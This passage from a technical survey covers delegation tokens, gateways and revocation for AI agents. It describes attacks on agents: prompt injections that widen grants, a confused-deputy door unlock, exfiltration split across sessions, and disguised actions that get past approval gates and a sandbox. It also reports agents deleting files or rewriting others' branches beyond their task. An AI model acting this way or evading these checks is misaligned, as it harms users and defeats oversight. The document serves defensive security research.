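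A list of actors doesn't limit what any of them can do. Suppose the coding agent's token covers only editing and tests, but a mistake in the authorization server's policy gives the sub-agent a token that also covers releases. The list is still accurate, since the maintainer did authorise the coding agent and the coding agent did call the sub-agent. The release service can't detect the mistake, because the token doesn't record what the coding agent was allowed to do. The service has to trust the authorization server to have narrowed the scope.

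That trust is often reasonable. The server can apply the company's latest policy at every hop and refuse a request that looks wrong. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposes an alternative to OAuth for agents but still considers OAuth better for logging people in to services within a single organisation. If one company runs the coding agent, the test machines and the release service, its own authorization server may be all it needs. However, each hop requires a call to that server, which is awkward for an agent that starts dozens of short-lived sub-agents. A service at another company may also have no arrangement with the server.

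### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Macaroons are tokens whose holder can narrow the authority they carry. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed them for cloud services as a more flexible kind of web cookie (*Macaroons*, 2014). A macaroon contains a list of conditions, called caveats, followed by a single check value. This value is computed with HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with text to give a short number. Nobody can feasibly compute the number without the key, or work out the key from the number.

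Suppose the company's test service makes a macaroon for the maintainer. The service has a secret key K and picks a random number n:

s₀ = HMAC(K, n)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "repository = parser")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "action = run tests")

The maintainer receives n and s₀. To narrow the macaroon for the coding agent, the maintainer's software uses s₀ as the key to compute s₁, then passes on n, s₁ and the repository caveat, but not s₀. The coding agent adds the caveat about tests in the same way and gives the sub-agent s₂. When the sub-agent makes a request, the service uses K to recompute s₀, s₁ and s₂ in order, and compares the result with the s₂ it received. It then checks that the request meets both caveats.

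The sub-agent can't drop the caveat about tests, because it would need s₁ and has only s₂. It can add more caveats, but every caveat has to hold, so a looser one has no effect. If one caveat limits spending to $5 and a later one limits it to $50, the limit is still $5.

A caveat can also require proof from a different service. In Birgisson and colleagues' example, someone emails a link to a private picture, and the link works only for people who can prove they belong to a group on an unrelated site. A caveat on the coding agent's macaroon could require fresh proof that a reviewer has approved the change.

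The main disadvantage is that checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone who has K can make a macaroon with no caveats. This is fine for a service that checks its own tokens, but works badly if tool servers at a dozen companies all have to check the same grant, since any of them could forge one. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that macaroons' only real advantages over older systems based on public-key certificates are efficiency and ease of adoption. A basic macaroon also works for whoever holds it, so a thief can use it for anything its caveats allow.

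Biscuit, an open-source token format hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, replaces the shared secret with signatures. The issuer signs the original grant with its private key. The token also carries a fresh private key, and the signed grant contains the matching public key. To narrow the token, the holder generates a new key pair, writes a block containing the new conditions and the new public key, and signs it with the private key that came with the token. The holder then replaces that private key with the new one. The next holder can add another block but can't remove this one, because the token no longer carries the key that signed it. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check every block but can't use that key to forge a grant.

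A holder can also seal a Biscuit token so that nobody can add more blocks. Biscuit expresses conditions in a small logic language, which allows rules such as "the tool is either search or browse, and the time is before noon".

### What has to shrink at each hop

Most of the newer designs for agents put a full list of permissions in every grant. A later list could therefore be wider than an earlier one, and the service has to compare them. Number the grants from 0, starting with the one from the original issuer. For every later grant i, the rule is:

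scopeᵢ ⊆ scopeᵢ₋₁, budgetᵢ ≤ budgetᵢ₋₁, expiryᵢ ≤ expiryᵢ₋₁

Each grant after the first can include only permissions from the grant before it, and it can't have a larger budget or last longer. If every grant follows this rule, the last one can't exceed the first in permissions, budget or duration.

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) requires the service to reject a grant that omits a limit set by the previous grant, because a grant with no budget limit allows unlimited spending. If the service doesn't recognise a type of limit, it must refuse the request instead of ignoring the limit.

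Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, also limits the arguments an agent may give to a tool. A grant could let an agent use the release tool only for a particular package and commit. If a malicious bug report then persuades the agent to try to release a different commit, the service refuses. Such a grant works much like one of Hardy's capabilities. But the maintainer has to know the commit before issuing the grant, so these grants suit the last step of a job better than open-ended debugging.

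Under Niyikiza's rules, once a grant restricts any argument of a tool, the service rejects every argument that the grant doesn't list. Adding an entry for another argument would permit something that the previous grant forbade, even though it might look like an extra restriction. A later grant must therefore list exactly the same arguments as the one before it.

Software sometimes can't easily tell whether one condition lies within another, and a common example is regular expressions, which describe patterns of text. The March 2026 version of Niyikiza's proposal accepts one regular expression as lying within another only if the two are identical. This never lets a wider pattern through, but it also blocks some patterns that are narrower.

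The budget rule limits each grant but not the total. A coding agent with a $5 budget could give 20 sub-agents 50 cents each. Each grant obeys the rule, but together they allow $10 of spending. Prakash describes a token's budget as a ceiling instead of a running balance and leaves the accounting to the system that runs the agents. Asor's token format doesn't limit how many sub-agents an agent can delegate to, and leaves any such limit to the infrastructure that issues the tokens.

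### Checking a three-hop chain

Suppose the company's authorization server, the maintainer and the coding agent each issue a grant one morning:

| Grant | From | To | Permissions in the repository | Budget | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Authorization server | Maintainer | Read, edit branches, run tests, release | $20.00 | 17:00 |
| 1 | Maintainer | Coding agent | Read, edit branches, run tests | $5.00 | 11:00 |
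| 2 | Coding agent | Test sub-agent | Read, run tests | $0.50 | 10:15 |

Each grant contains its recipient's public key. Grants 1 and 2 each also contain a hash of the previous grant, and grant 0 limits the chain to three grants.

At 10:05 the sub-agent asks the test service for a run that will cost up to $0.30, and sends all three grants with its request. The service goes through these checks, which follow Asor's procedure with Niyikiza's rule about who signs:

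1. **Signatures.** Grant 0 has a valid signature from the authorization server. The maintainer's key, which is in grant 0, matches the signature on grant 1. The coding agent's key, which is in grant 1, matches the signature on grant 2.
2. **Links.** The service hashes grant 0 and finds the same value in grant 1. It does the same for grants 1 and 2.
3. **Length.** The chain has three grants, which is the most that grant 0 allows.
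4. **Limits.** Every permission in grant 2 is in grant 1, and every permission in grant 1 is in grant 0. The budgets and expiry times also pass, since $0.50 ≤ $5.00 ≤ $20.00 and 10:15 is before 11:00, which is before 17:00.
5. **Time.** None of the grants has expired at 10:05.
6. **Holder.** The sub-agent has signed this request with the private key that matches the public key in grant 2.
7. **Cancellation.** None of the grants is on the service's saved list of cancelled grants.
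8. **Request.** Grant 2 allows the sub-agent to run tests, and $0.30 is within its budget.

The service runs the tests. It needed only the authorization server's public key and a reasonably recent list of cancelled grants, so it didn't have to contact the server, the maintainer or the coding agent.

Suppose an injection in an error message gets the coding agent to add "release" to the permissions in grant 2, and the sub-agent takes the chain to the release service. The signatures are valid because the coding agent did sign this grant, and the links and length are fine too. But grant 1 doesn't include releases, so the chain fails the check on limits and the service rejects the whole chain. It would do the same if the coding agent had left the permissions alone but set the budget at $6.

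The sub-agent also has a copy of grant 0, which does allow releases. It can't use that grant by itself, because the request would need a signature from the maintainer's private key. For the same reason, the coding agent can't skip grant 1 and attach a wider grant directly to grant 0. A token like the one Cline lost needs no such signature, so anyone who holds it can use it.

The hashes are useful when an agent holds several grants. If the maintainer gives the coding agent two grants with the same permissions, one for each of two bugs, the hash shows which grant the sub-agent's grant came from. Without it, someone could present the sub-agent's work on one bug as part of the other, and every other check might still pass.

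### Current proposals

Biscuit specifies a token, but not how an agent gets an identity or how the token reaches a tool server. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) adds both. A long-lived agent has an identifier under its owner's web domain, where a service can look up the agent's public key. A short-lived sub-agent uses its public key as its identifier, so the coding agent can create one without registering it anywhere. Every grant must include a note about its purpose. After finishing the work, the agent can add a signed entry with the cost and a hash of the result, though this is only the agent's own account unless someone else checks and countersigns it.

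Prakash's measurements suggest that speed is no reason to avoid delegation chains. Each extra grant adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a token with five of them takes less than a millisecond. In ten runs of a two-agent task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an older model, AIP accounted for about 2.4 milliseconds of the 2.75-second average, and the model accounted for nearly all the rest.

Prakash also tested AIP against 600 attacks, 100 each of six kinds of invalid request, including expired and altered tokens. AIP rejected them all, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because any software that implements the rules correctly should do the same. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds. It missed chains that were too long and grants with an empty purpose note because it has no length limit or purpose note to check. AIP accepts any purpose note that isn't empty, so a compromised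 agent could write a false one.

The other proposals are Internet-Drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the OAuth standards. An Internet-Draft is a working document that expires after six months unless someone updates it. Asor's and Niyikiza's drafts let an agent pass on a narrower version of its own grant without contacting a server.

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the authorization server involved at every hop. It extends token exchange with a record of each delegation, which can include the scope and a detailed policy for that hop. The server signs every record. If the delegating agent signs too, neither can later invent or deny a delegation alone. The server can also pause to ask the user for approval, such as the first time an agent delegates to one it hasn't used before. That would be a sensible precaution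 before the coding agent hands part of its job to another company's agent.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) covers the path of a request and leaves its permissions to other rules. The draft has six versions, one for each combination of two kinds of evidence and three levels of disclosure. The evidence is either the authorization server's statement or a signed proof from each agent. A service may see the full path, part of it or only the current actor, since a company may not want every supplier to know who else is involved in a job. A path can satisfy the draft even if every agent on it has full permissions, so the draft's rules alone would not have caught the widened grant in the example.

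| Proposal | Who signs each hop | What has to shrink | Can the service check it offline? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (Jones and colleagues) | Authorization server | Nothing, though the server can narrow the scope | It can check the final token, but not whether each hop narrowed it | Published standard since 2020 |
| AIP (Prakash) | The agent that passes on authority | Tools, budget, lifetime | Yes, once it has the original issuer's public key | Research design with working code |
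| Attenuating tokens (Niyikiza) | The holder of the previous grant | Tools, arguments, lifetime, chain length | Yes | Draft of June 2026, expires December 17 |
| Agent delegation chain (Asor) | Not specified after the first grant | Actions, targets, numerical limits, lifetime, chain length | Yes, with a saved list of cancelled grants | Draft of August 2026, expires February 28, 2027 |
| Delegation records (Liu and colleagues) | Authorization server, and optionally the delegating agent | Scope, and any attached policy | It can check signatures if it has the keys, but every new hop needs the server | Draft of June 2026, expires December 8 |
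| Actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | Authorization server, and in some versions each agent | Nothing | It can check the path it is shown, but every new hop needs the server | Draft of June 2026, expires December 17 |

Asor's draft requires valid signatures on all the grants but doesn't specify whose key must sign the later ones. If a service accepted any valid signature, someone who had only copied a grant could extend it. Niyikiza's rule that the previous holder must sign prevents this, and Asor could easily adopt it.

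The two drafts also use the same name for their limit on chain length but count grants differently. A limit of 3 allows three grants under Asor's rule and four under Niyikiza's, so software written for one could reject a valid chain from the other. Asor intends the two designs to converge.

None of these drafts is a standard yet. The IETF lists Niyikiza's as an individual submission, meaning no working group has adopted it. When Niyikiza announced the June version, he asked the OAuth working group whether it considered the problem within its scope. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), another draft, says that OAuth's existing specifications don't represent delegated actors consistently. A company that builds on any of these drafts now should expect to change its software later.

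### How many agents have an identity to check

A service can check a delegation chain only if it authenticates its callers, and many tool servers don't. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, all of which lacked authentication. The scan covered only the servers it could find, so it is probably weak evidence about servers inside company networks. MCP now supports optional OAuth, but the 2025 figure doesn't show how many operators have since turned it on.

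In a survey of work on AI agents from April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a delegation chain of more than one hop. They also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities, such as service accounts and keys, which outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1. Most of these are not AI agents, but the ratio gives an idea of how many credentials a company already has to track before agents start creating sub-agents.

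The 45.6% of organisations whose agents use shared API keys can't build a useful chain yet, because the last grant has to name one agent and a shared key doesn't identify one. They could start by giving each agent its own identity and a short-lived, narrowly scoped token, which ordinary OAuth already supports. The logs would then distinguish the coding agent's actions from the maintainer's, and the agent would lose its permission to publish releases. The test sub-agent would also need its own token, or it would still have all the coding agent's permissions.

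## What a valid delegation chain leaves undecided

A valid chain shows that a request falls within authority that somebody passed on. It doesn't show why the agent made the request or what else it has done. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, also point out that permission at one boundary doesn't carry over to the next. For example, an agent can have permission to read a document without having permission to send it anywhere.

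In each of these situations, the coding agent or its test sub-agent has a chain that passes every check, but the service should probably refuse the request:

- **Hijacked within its scope.** A malicious bug report leads the agent to weaken a security check on a branch it may edit.
- **A harmful combination.** The agent may read the company's private repository and edit branches in the public one. It copies a password from the private repository to the public one.
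- **Outside the task.** With no attacker involved, the agent rewrites a colleague's unfinished branch to get the tests to pass.
- **Withdrawn authority.** The maintainer cancels the agent's grant at 10:06. The test service last updated its list of cancelled grants at 10:00, so it keeps running the sub-agent's jobs.

### How much a narrow scope prevents

Narrow grants stop many of a hijacked agent's actions. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, took single requests from five small models that had just read an injection and sent each one unchanged to a service under different kinds of token, all with valid signatures. The 128 scenarios involved files, calendars, mail and payments. With a broad token, 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions caused harm, depending on the model. With a token limited to the task's actions and resources, none did, and the service still accepted every request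 that the task permitted.

The zero follows largely from the definitions. Hagverdiyev listed the permitted actions and resources for each task, counted an action as harmful only if it was not on the list, and put the same list in the narrow token. The test would therefore miss harm done through a permitted action, such as the coding agent's edits to the branch.

### Bounded Agents

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a gateway outside the model that checks each tool call against both the agent's grant and its earlier actions in the session. A scope S has four parts: permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D, and forbidden combinations of actions X. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the delegating agent's scope with the scope for the new agent's role:

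S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Permissions can only shrink, as in other attenuating tokens, while the list of forbidden combinations can only grow.

The gateway also limits the blast radius. Each resource r has a score from 0 to 1 for the harm it could lead to, and each agent has a ceiling. An agent can reach only:

R ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling − amount already used}

Suppose the coding agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.2, which leaves 0.8. Muruaga suggests cutting the ceiling to 70% at each hop, so the sub-agent's ceiling is 0.7. The sub-agent also inherits the 0.2 already used, which leaves it 0.5. With the paper's example scores, the coding agent could still reach a customer record (0.72), but the sub-agent could reach nothing riskier than a shared team document (0.40).

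The reachable set can't grow through delegation, because a sub-agent has no resources that its parent lacks, its ceiling is no higher, and its used amount is no lower. The same is true at every later hop. But the set doesn't have to shrink. If the sub-agent receives the same permissions and ceiling as the coding agent, a hijacker can do as much harm from either one.

To deal with combinations, the gateway records the types of action taken during the session. If X contains the pair "read private data" and "write somewhere public", the agent may do either but not both, because the gateway refuses whichever comes second. A forbidden outcome that needs both actions in a listed pair therefore can't happen. The gateway can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a secret, writing it to a file and then sending the file to a colleague.

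That guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- **The list is complete.** Every forbidden outcome must require at least one combination on the list.
- **The gateway admits actions one at a time.** Otherwise, one sub-agent could read private data while another writes to a public page, and neither check would see the other action.
- **The infrastructure is honest.** An attacker can't take over the gateway, the identity system, the policy engine, the signed policy, the approval service or the log.

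Even a complete list can block legitimate work, because a rule against combining the private and public repositories also stops the coding agent from using the private one to fix a bug in the public one. Muruaga lets the declared task lift a restriction on a pair before the session starts, but then the rule no longer prevents the leak.

### Tests with the attack call inserted

Most tests of agent defences depend partly on how often the model falls for an injection. Muruaga removed that factor by inserting the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate call, in 609 pairings of AgentDojo tasks and attacks:

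| Type of attack | Success with no defence | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as adding calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker's call was the same type as an action the user's task needed. The other four deleted files after reading them, and the list did not include that pair of actions.

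On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data when it had the full list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. Even with the full list, 60.4% of the 510 direct-harm attacks got through, because they used a single permitted action and the list forbids only combinations.

The checks also interfered with legitimate work. Across 949 pairings, average utility fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human approved them.

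These results are good evidence that the gateway enforces its rules whatever the model does. They are weaker evidence about how well a company could write the rules, because Muruaga configured them separately for each benchmark setting and the inserted attacks didn't adapt to refusals. Progent, which applies hand-written rules to individual calls and their arguments, also reduced attack success to zero in the settings available for comparison, with similar utility, so AgentDojo may not be a demanding test of combination rules.

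Muruaga also designed 24 attacks on the system, and one worked. It read the data in one session and sent it out in another, and the gateway's record covers only a single session. The coding agent's saved notes, or a cache that its sessions share, could carry data from one session to another.

### Checking where an argument came from

AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) covers some of the single actions that combination rules miss. Its policy can mark arguments as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment, and AgentCap refuses a call if a sensitive argument's value came only from untrusted text. It also forbids some combinations and issues a new short-lived token for each approved request. In the paper's example policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

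With GPT-5.4, AgentCap cut the attack success rate from 33.2% to zero on AgentDojo and from 12.0% to zero on InjecAgent. With the older GPT-4o, 5.1% of attacks on AgentDojo and 8.6% on InjecAgent still succeeded, some because the policy had not marked the relevant argument or had left its source unlabelled. Utility on AgentDojo tasks without attacks fell by 3.1 points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once and left adaptive attacks to future work.

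As with FIDES, the coding agent's owner could require trusted values for a release but not for edits, because the agent has to write code after reading a stranger's report.

### Misusing another agent's authority

An agent can also get another agent to do what it can't do itself. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) demonstrates this with a third-party search agent that had hidden instructions to ask a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent complied. It was a confused deputy with the authority to open the door, so a check of that authority would have passed.

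Their defence, SEAgent, is a form of mandatory access control, in which a system-wide policy, not the individual agents, determines which interactions are allowed. SEAgent keeps a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases, which people label in advance with help from a model. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool above low sensitivity, however many agents are in between, and this stops the search agent's request from opening the door.

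SEAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero and stopped every attack on an extended version of InjecAgent. There is less evidence on confused deputies, because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for them and relied on the door example. In a test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two, both after the agent consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled untrusted.

False alarms would be a bigger problem for the coding agent. Another of SEAgent's standard rules blocks the agent from writing with any tool of moderate or high sensitivity after it reads unverified outside text, which includes every bug report. The owner could label branch edits as low sensitivity, but SEAgent would then also allow the edit that weakens the security check. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder advised denying access by default.

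### Actions outside the task

Agents also misuse permissions without an attacker. *SNARE (2026)* ran four coding agents with five models on harmless tasks. In 19.51% of 10,000 runs, the agent took a step that the task did not authorise, such as deleting files. That overstates the usual rate, because the test software kept choosing the scenarios that most often led to such steps. The rate varied almost twelvefold across pairings of agent and model.

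*Overeager Coding Agents (2026)* observes that users rarely list which actions are off-limits, so a system can't rely on them to state what a task allows. Task completion doesn't show whether an agent overstepped, since an agent can exceed its instructions and still finish the task. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization (2026)* therefore scores completion and overstepping separately, in tasks built from real cases of agents exceeding their instructions.

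Ordinary permissions leave out most of what a user means. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents (2026)* gives the example of `files.read`, which doesn't specify the purpose, the relevant documents, who may receive the contents or when the task ends. Newer token formats can carry these details, but someone still has to work them out from the user's plain-language request.

In Muruaga's design, whoever starts the session lists the resources and actions the task permits and anything the agent must not touch. These limits produced most of the reduction in destruction and manipulation. Like Niyikiza's limits on arguments, they suit a narrow job better than open-ended debugging. But even for debugging, the maintainer could put other people's branches off limits, which would protect the colleague's unfinished work.

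### Asking a model to judge intent

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) uses a small language model to check whether each delegated task is consistent with the user's original goal. A keyword filter first looks for obviously malicious wording. If the model then finds a contradiction, the system can overrule the model when the task description contains harmless-sounding words such as "verify" or "calculate" and no suspicious ones.

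As supplied, the model detected 1.7% of malicious tasks. After training on 190 examples of government delegation, it detected 88.3%, but on its own it also flagged 12.3% of legitimate tasks. In a separate test with carefully reworded malicious tasks, the intent check caught 3 of 23 (13%).

Some descriptions don't contain enough information for any judge to tell whether the task is harmful. One of Patil's eight examples, "Generate statistical summary of claim denial patterns", could be part of a quality review or an attempt to deny more claims. Likewise, "simplify the login checks" could describe a sensible clean-up or sabotage.

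SentinelAgent's other checks are fixed rules about which calls an agent may make and what types of output it may produce. On Patil's benchmark of 516 scenarios, these rules alone detected all 150 attacks with no false alarms, so the intent check caught no additional attacks, though it can stop an attack earlier, before the agent receives a token. But Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence, and built the attacks to be detectable by one of the checks. An attacker who uses a permitted call, produces a permitted type of output and describes the task innocently would get past all the checks.

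*Agent-Sentry (2026)* uses a model as a judge only for calls that it can't settle by checking where the data came from. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill whose account number is in a file, for example, the number has to come from untrusted text. The judge receives the request, the proposed call and an excerpt of the file, and checks for signs that someone inserted a different number. It has to read any text the attacker inserted, so a well-written injection might mislead it too.

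In AgentCap, the agent's own model declares the purpose of each call. This declaration only ties the token to one purpose from a list that the policy already permits, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't treat it as evidence of good intentions. A model's assessment of intent seems safest in a similarly limited role, where it can block an action or refer it to a person but can't expand the agent's authority. Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish an action's relevance to a task from permission to perform it.

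### Withdrawing a grant that others already hold

When the maintainer cancels the coding agent's grant at 10:06, the sub-agent's grant still has nine minutes left and the coding agent's has 54. A service that checks chains offline will keep accepting each grant until that grant expires or the service receives a newer list of cancelled grants.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents (2026)* suggests tokens that expire after about five minutes, so agents must keep renewing them. If the server does not renew the token for a cancelled grant, the agent loses access within five minutes. But an agent that works for eight hours needs about 96 tokens, and if the server goes down, every agent stops within five minutes. A service could instead look up each grant when it is used. This nearly eliminates the delay in cutting off access, but every request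 then depends on the lookup service and has to wait for its response.

AgentCap checks for cancellation at every hop, from the last grant back to the first, without reusing earlier results. Cancelling the coding agent's grant therefore blocks the sub-agent too. Checking a three-level chain takes about 0.15 milliseconds, but only because the gateway has the current cancellation records. These records are harder to share between separately run organisations, and AgentCap leaves delegation between such organisations to future work.

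AgentCap can also withdraw authority automatically. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score after every refused or abnormal call. With the default settings, an agent loses write permission after two such calls and all its permissions after three. This limits how long a hijacked agent can probe for gaps, but a stranger could disable the coding agent by getting it to make three forbidden requests.

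A company can let cancellation take effect faster for some actions than for others. SentinelAgent checks with its central service before each high-risk call, checks medium-risk permissions at intervals, and reviews low-risk calls afterwards. For the coding agent, a release could require an online check, and reading public code could rely on a saved list. Cancelling the grant would then block releases immediately, and an outage of the central service would stop releases but not the agent's other work.

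### Shared agents and unfinished jobs

Cancellation is harder when several agents delegate to the same one. Suppose the coding agent and a documentation agent both use the test sub-agent. Cancelling the coding agent's delegation shouldn't stop the documentation tests, but it would if the system revokes everything below the cancelled grant. A system that cancels only within one company could instead miss an agent further down the chain at another company.

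Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the right set as the agents that had a valid path from an original issuer before the cancellation and have none afterwards:

T = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the graph of delegations, e is the cancelled delegation, and reach gives the agents with a valid path. The test sub-agent stays active because it still has a path through the documentation agent. If both delegations end at the same time, the system has to remove both before recalculating. If it evaluated each cancellation separately, the sub-agent would stay active because each calculation would still count the other path.

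In 13 of the 25 sample workflows that Liu, Yu and Jiang ran, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. Their method lets a service work out the right set from signed records without querying a central server, but only for cancellations it has already received.

Keeping the sub-agent active is also risky because it might finish the cancelled job using the documentation agent's authority. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) would require a record of which grant supports each job. A job could switch to another grant only if that grant independently covers the work.

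They also explain why the usual signs that an agent has stopped can mislead:

| What the maintainer sees | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| The task service acknowledges the cancellation | Work already under way, or passed to another agent, may finish |
| The agent's process has exited | Queued and scheduled jobs may run |
| The server has revoked the agent's token | Other credentials obtained with that token may still work |

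Zhu and Wang's protocol first prevents any new delegation under the cancelled grant. Each service then blocks further actions under it, reports what it had already accepted, and accounts for messages still in transit. If a service doesn't respond, the result is "indeterminate", so a timeout never counts as a successful shutdown. The protocol gave the expected result in all 17 test cases, but all were simulations without real outside services. It can't confirm a shutdown if any service involved provides no way to check or block its pending work.

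A company can get some of the benefit with less effort by having the release service check the grant both when the agent submits the job and just before publishing. A release still queued at 10:06 would then fail, even if the maintainer had forgotten about it.

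## Using the controls together, and the assumptions they share

A malicious package may pass a provenance check and still do little damage if it runs in a sandbox with no release token. The argument for using several controls is that an attacker has to defeat all of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows that if each of ten safeguards fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion attempts. But if a single fault can defeat every safeguard, the chance of total failure is at least the chance of that fault, however many safeguards there are.

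Independence is hard to get. Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of that experiment in which 48 programs written by five coding agents also had many failures in common.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect on checks of agents' actions. The checks were a set of fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and several language models acting as judges. Of 1,119 sample actions, 560 should have been blocked:

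| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected to get past both, if independent | Actually got past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks:

n = ln P / ln g

P is the share of harmful actions that every check misses, and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The rules and one model together are equivalent to about 2.1 independent checks, while the two models together are equivalent to only 1.3.

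A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other checks. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's misses by 20% but caught nothing that groups of three models had let through. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions, yet it stopped two or three that each group of three models had missed. The results don't cover attackers who adapt to the checks, and even without such attackers, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in an unfamiliar set.

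### Four compromises of the coding agent

Suppose the company uses all four controls. A reader with no tools handles bug reports. Packages and tests run in a sandbox without credentials, and the host checks provenance before installing anything. The release service accepts a request only if it comes with a delegation chain and is signed with the agent's private key. In the last row of the table, the company also still has an old-style publishing token.

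| Compromise | Privilege separation | Namespace isolation | Provenance attestation | Delegation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bug report | Prevents the text from commanding the actor, but not from misleading it | Limits harm to the project's files and permitted services | Only records the origin of a bad release | Limits the agent to the actions in its grant |
| Malicious package | Limits the code to the installer's powers | Limits what the code can read and contact | Prevents installation if the origin looks wrong; otherwise only records it | Limits the code to the test sub-agent's grant |
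| Sandbox flaw | Limits harm if the actor runs on another machine | Fails, unless there is a second boundary | May record a changed host program when it next starts | Limits the attacker to grants whose keys are on the machine |
| Stolen publishing token | Prevents the theft if no exposed part holds the token | Prevents theft from inside the sandbox if a broker outside holds the token | Prevents installation by users who require provenance | Prevents misuse only once the registry stops accepting the token |

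The sandbox flaw is the hardest to contain because the host program enforces the tool lists, checks packages and writes the log. An attacker who escapes the sandbox and takes over that program can defeat all three controls. The company can reduce this risk by putting the release service's checks and a copy of the log on a different machine, under a different administrator account.

Combining checks also doesn't help with an attack that none of them covers. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026) added policy, credential and attestation checks to one system and sent it 2,000 synthetic requests. The credential and attestation checks each caught cases that the other missed. But prompt injection, poisoned memory and conflicting policy rules partly succeeded in every configuration, including the one with all the checks.

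### Approval tied to the exact bytes

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tests a combination of a policy check and a sandbox. The design divides each action among four roles:

1. The planner drafts the action. It can submit a structured record with the type of operation and the full file path, so that nobody has to interpret a shell command.
2. The policy gate allows the action, refuses it or asks a human. If the human doesn't answer, the gate refuses.
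3. The executor checks the approval again and runs the action.
4. The auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

The agent cannot write to the gate, its policy or the log. Each approval works only once and contains a hash of the exact file that will run.

Jing added both features after tests showed they were needed. An early version tied the approval to a description of the action, so the agent could change the file after the gate approved it. In a live test, two of seven such changes deleted a decoy file. Having the executor check the hash raised the share of blocked attacks on the approval process from 61.3% to 90.3%. Another version let the agent reuse old approvals.

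The benchmark has 313 cases. The main result comes from 117 of them, in which the agent tries to get a forbidden action past the gate by disguising it:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The last step is good evidence for combining controls, because only the sandbox changed. The gate relies on a description that an attacker can disguise, while the sandbox limits what the command can change however the attacker describes it.

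The 7.7% figure relies on a software model of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attacks in the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could be judged (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, since the model had predicted a different five cases. One of the five real cases was a true escape, because the sandbox blocked deletions outside the workspace only on the same disk volume. In a separate comparison, switching the real sandbox off let 45 of 88 attacks run that it had blocked.

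The full system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), while the gate alone refused none. The gate allowed work in the temporary folder, but the sandbox didn't. Giving both the same list of permitted folders should remove most of these refusals.

Jing's tests found four bugs that design reviews had missed. One made the gate always refuse some kinds of request, so the system looked safer than it was. Another lost log entries when several processes wrote at once, with losses rising from 9.7% with two writers to 31.3% with eight. A file lock fixed this but made each write about 4.5 times slower. The tests ran on one Windows machine and left out malicious packages, so they provide little evidence about the second row of the table of compromises.

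### A build that separates writing code from running it

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents, which Amazon researchers wrote in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. An agent in L3M needs a capability token for each kind of access, such as editing a particular folder or contacting a particular website. The paper takes an old rule from operating systems, that no page of memory may be both writable and executable, and applies it to the authority of agents.

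In its staged build, one agent prepares the program and another runs it:

| Stage | Agent | What it can read | Network access | What it can write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
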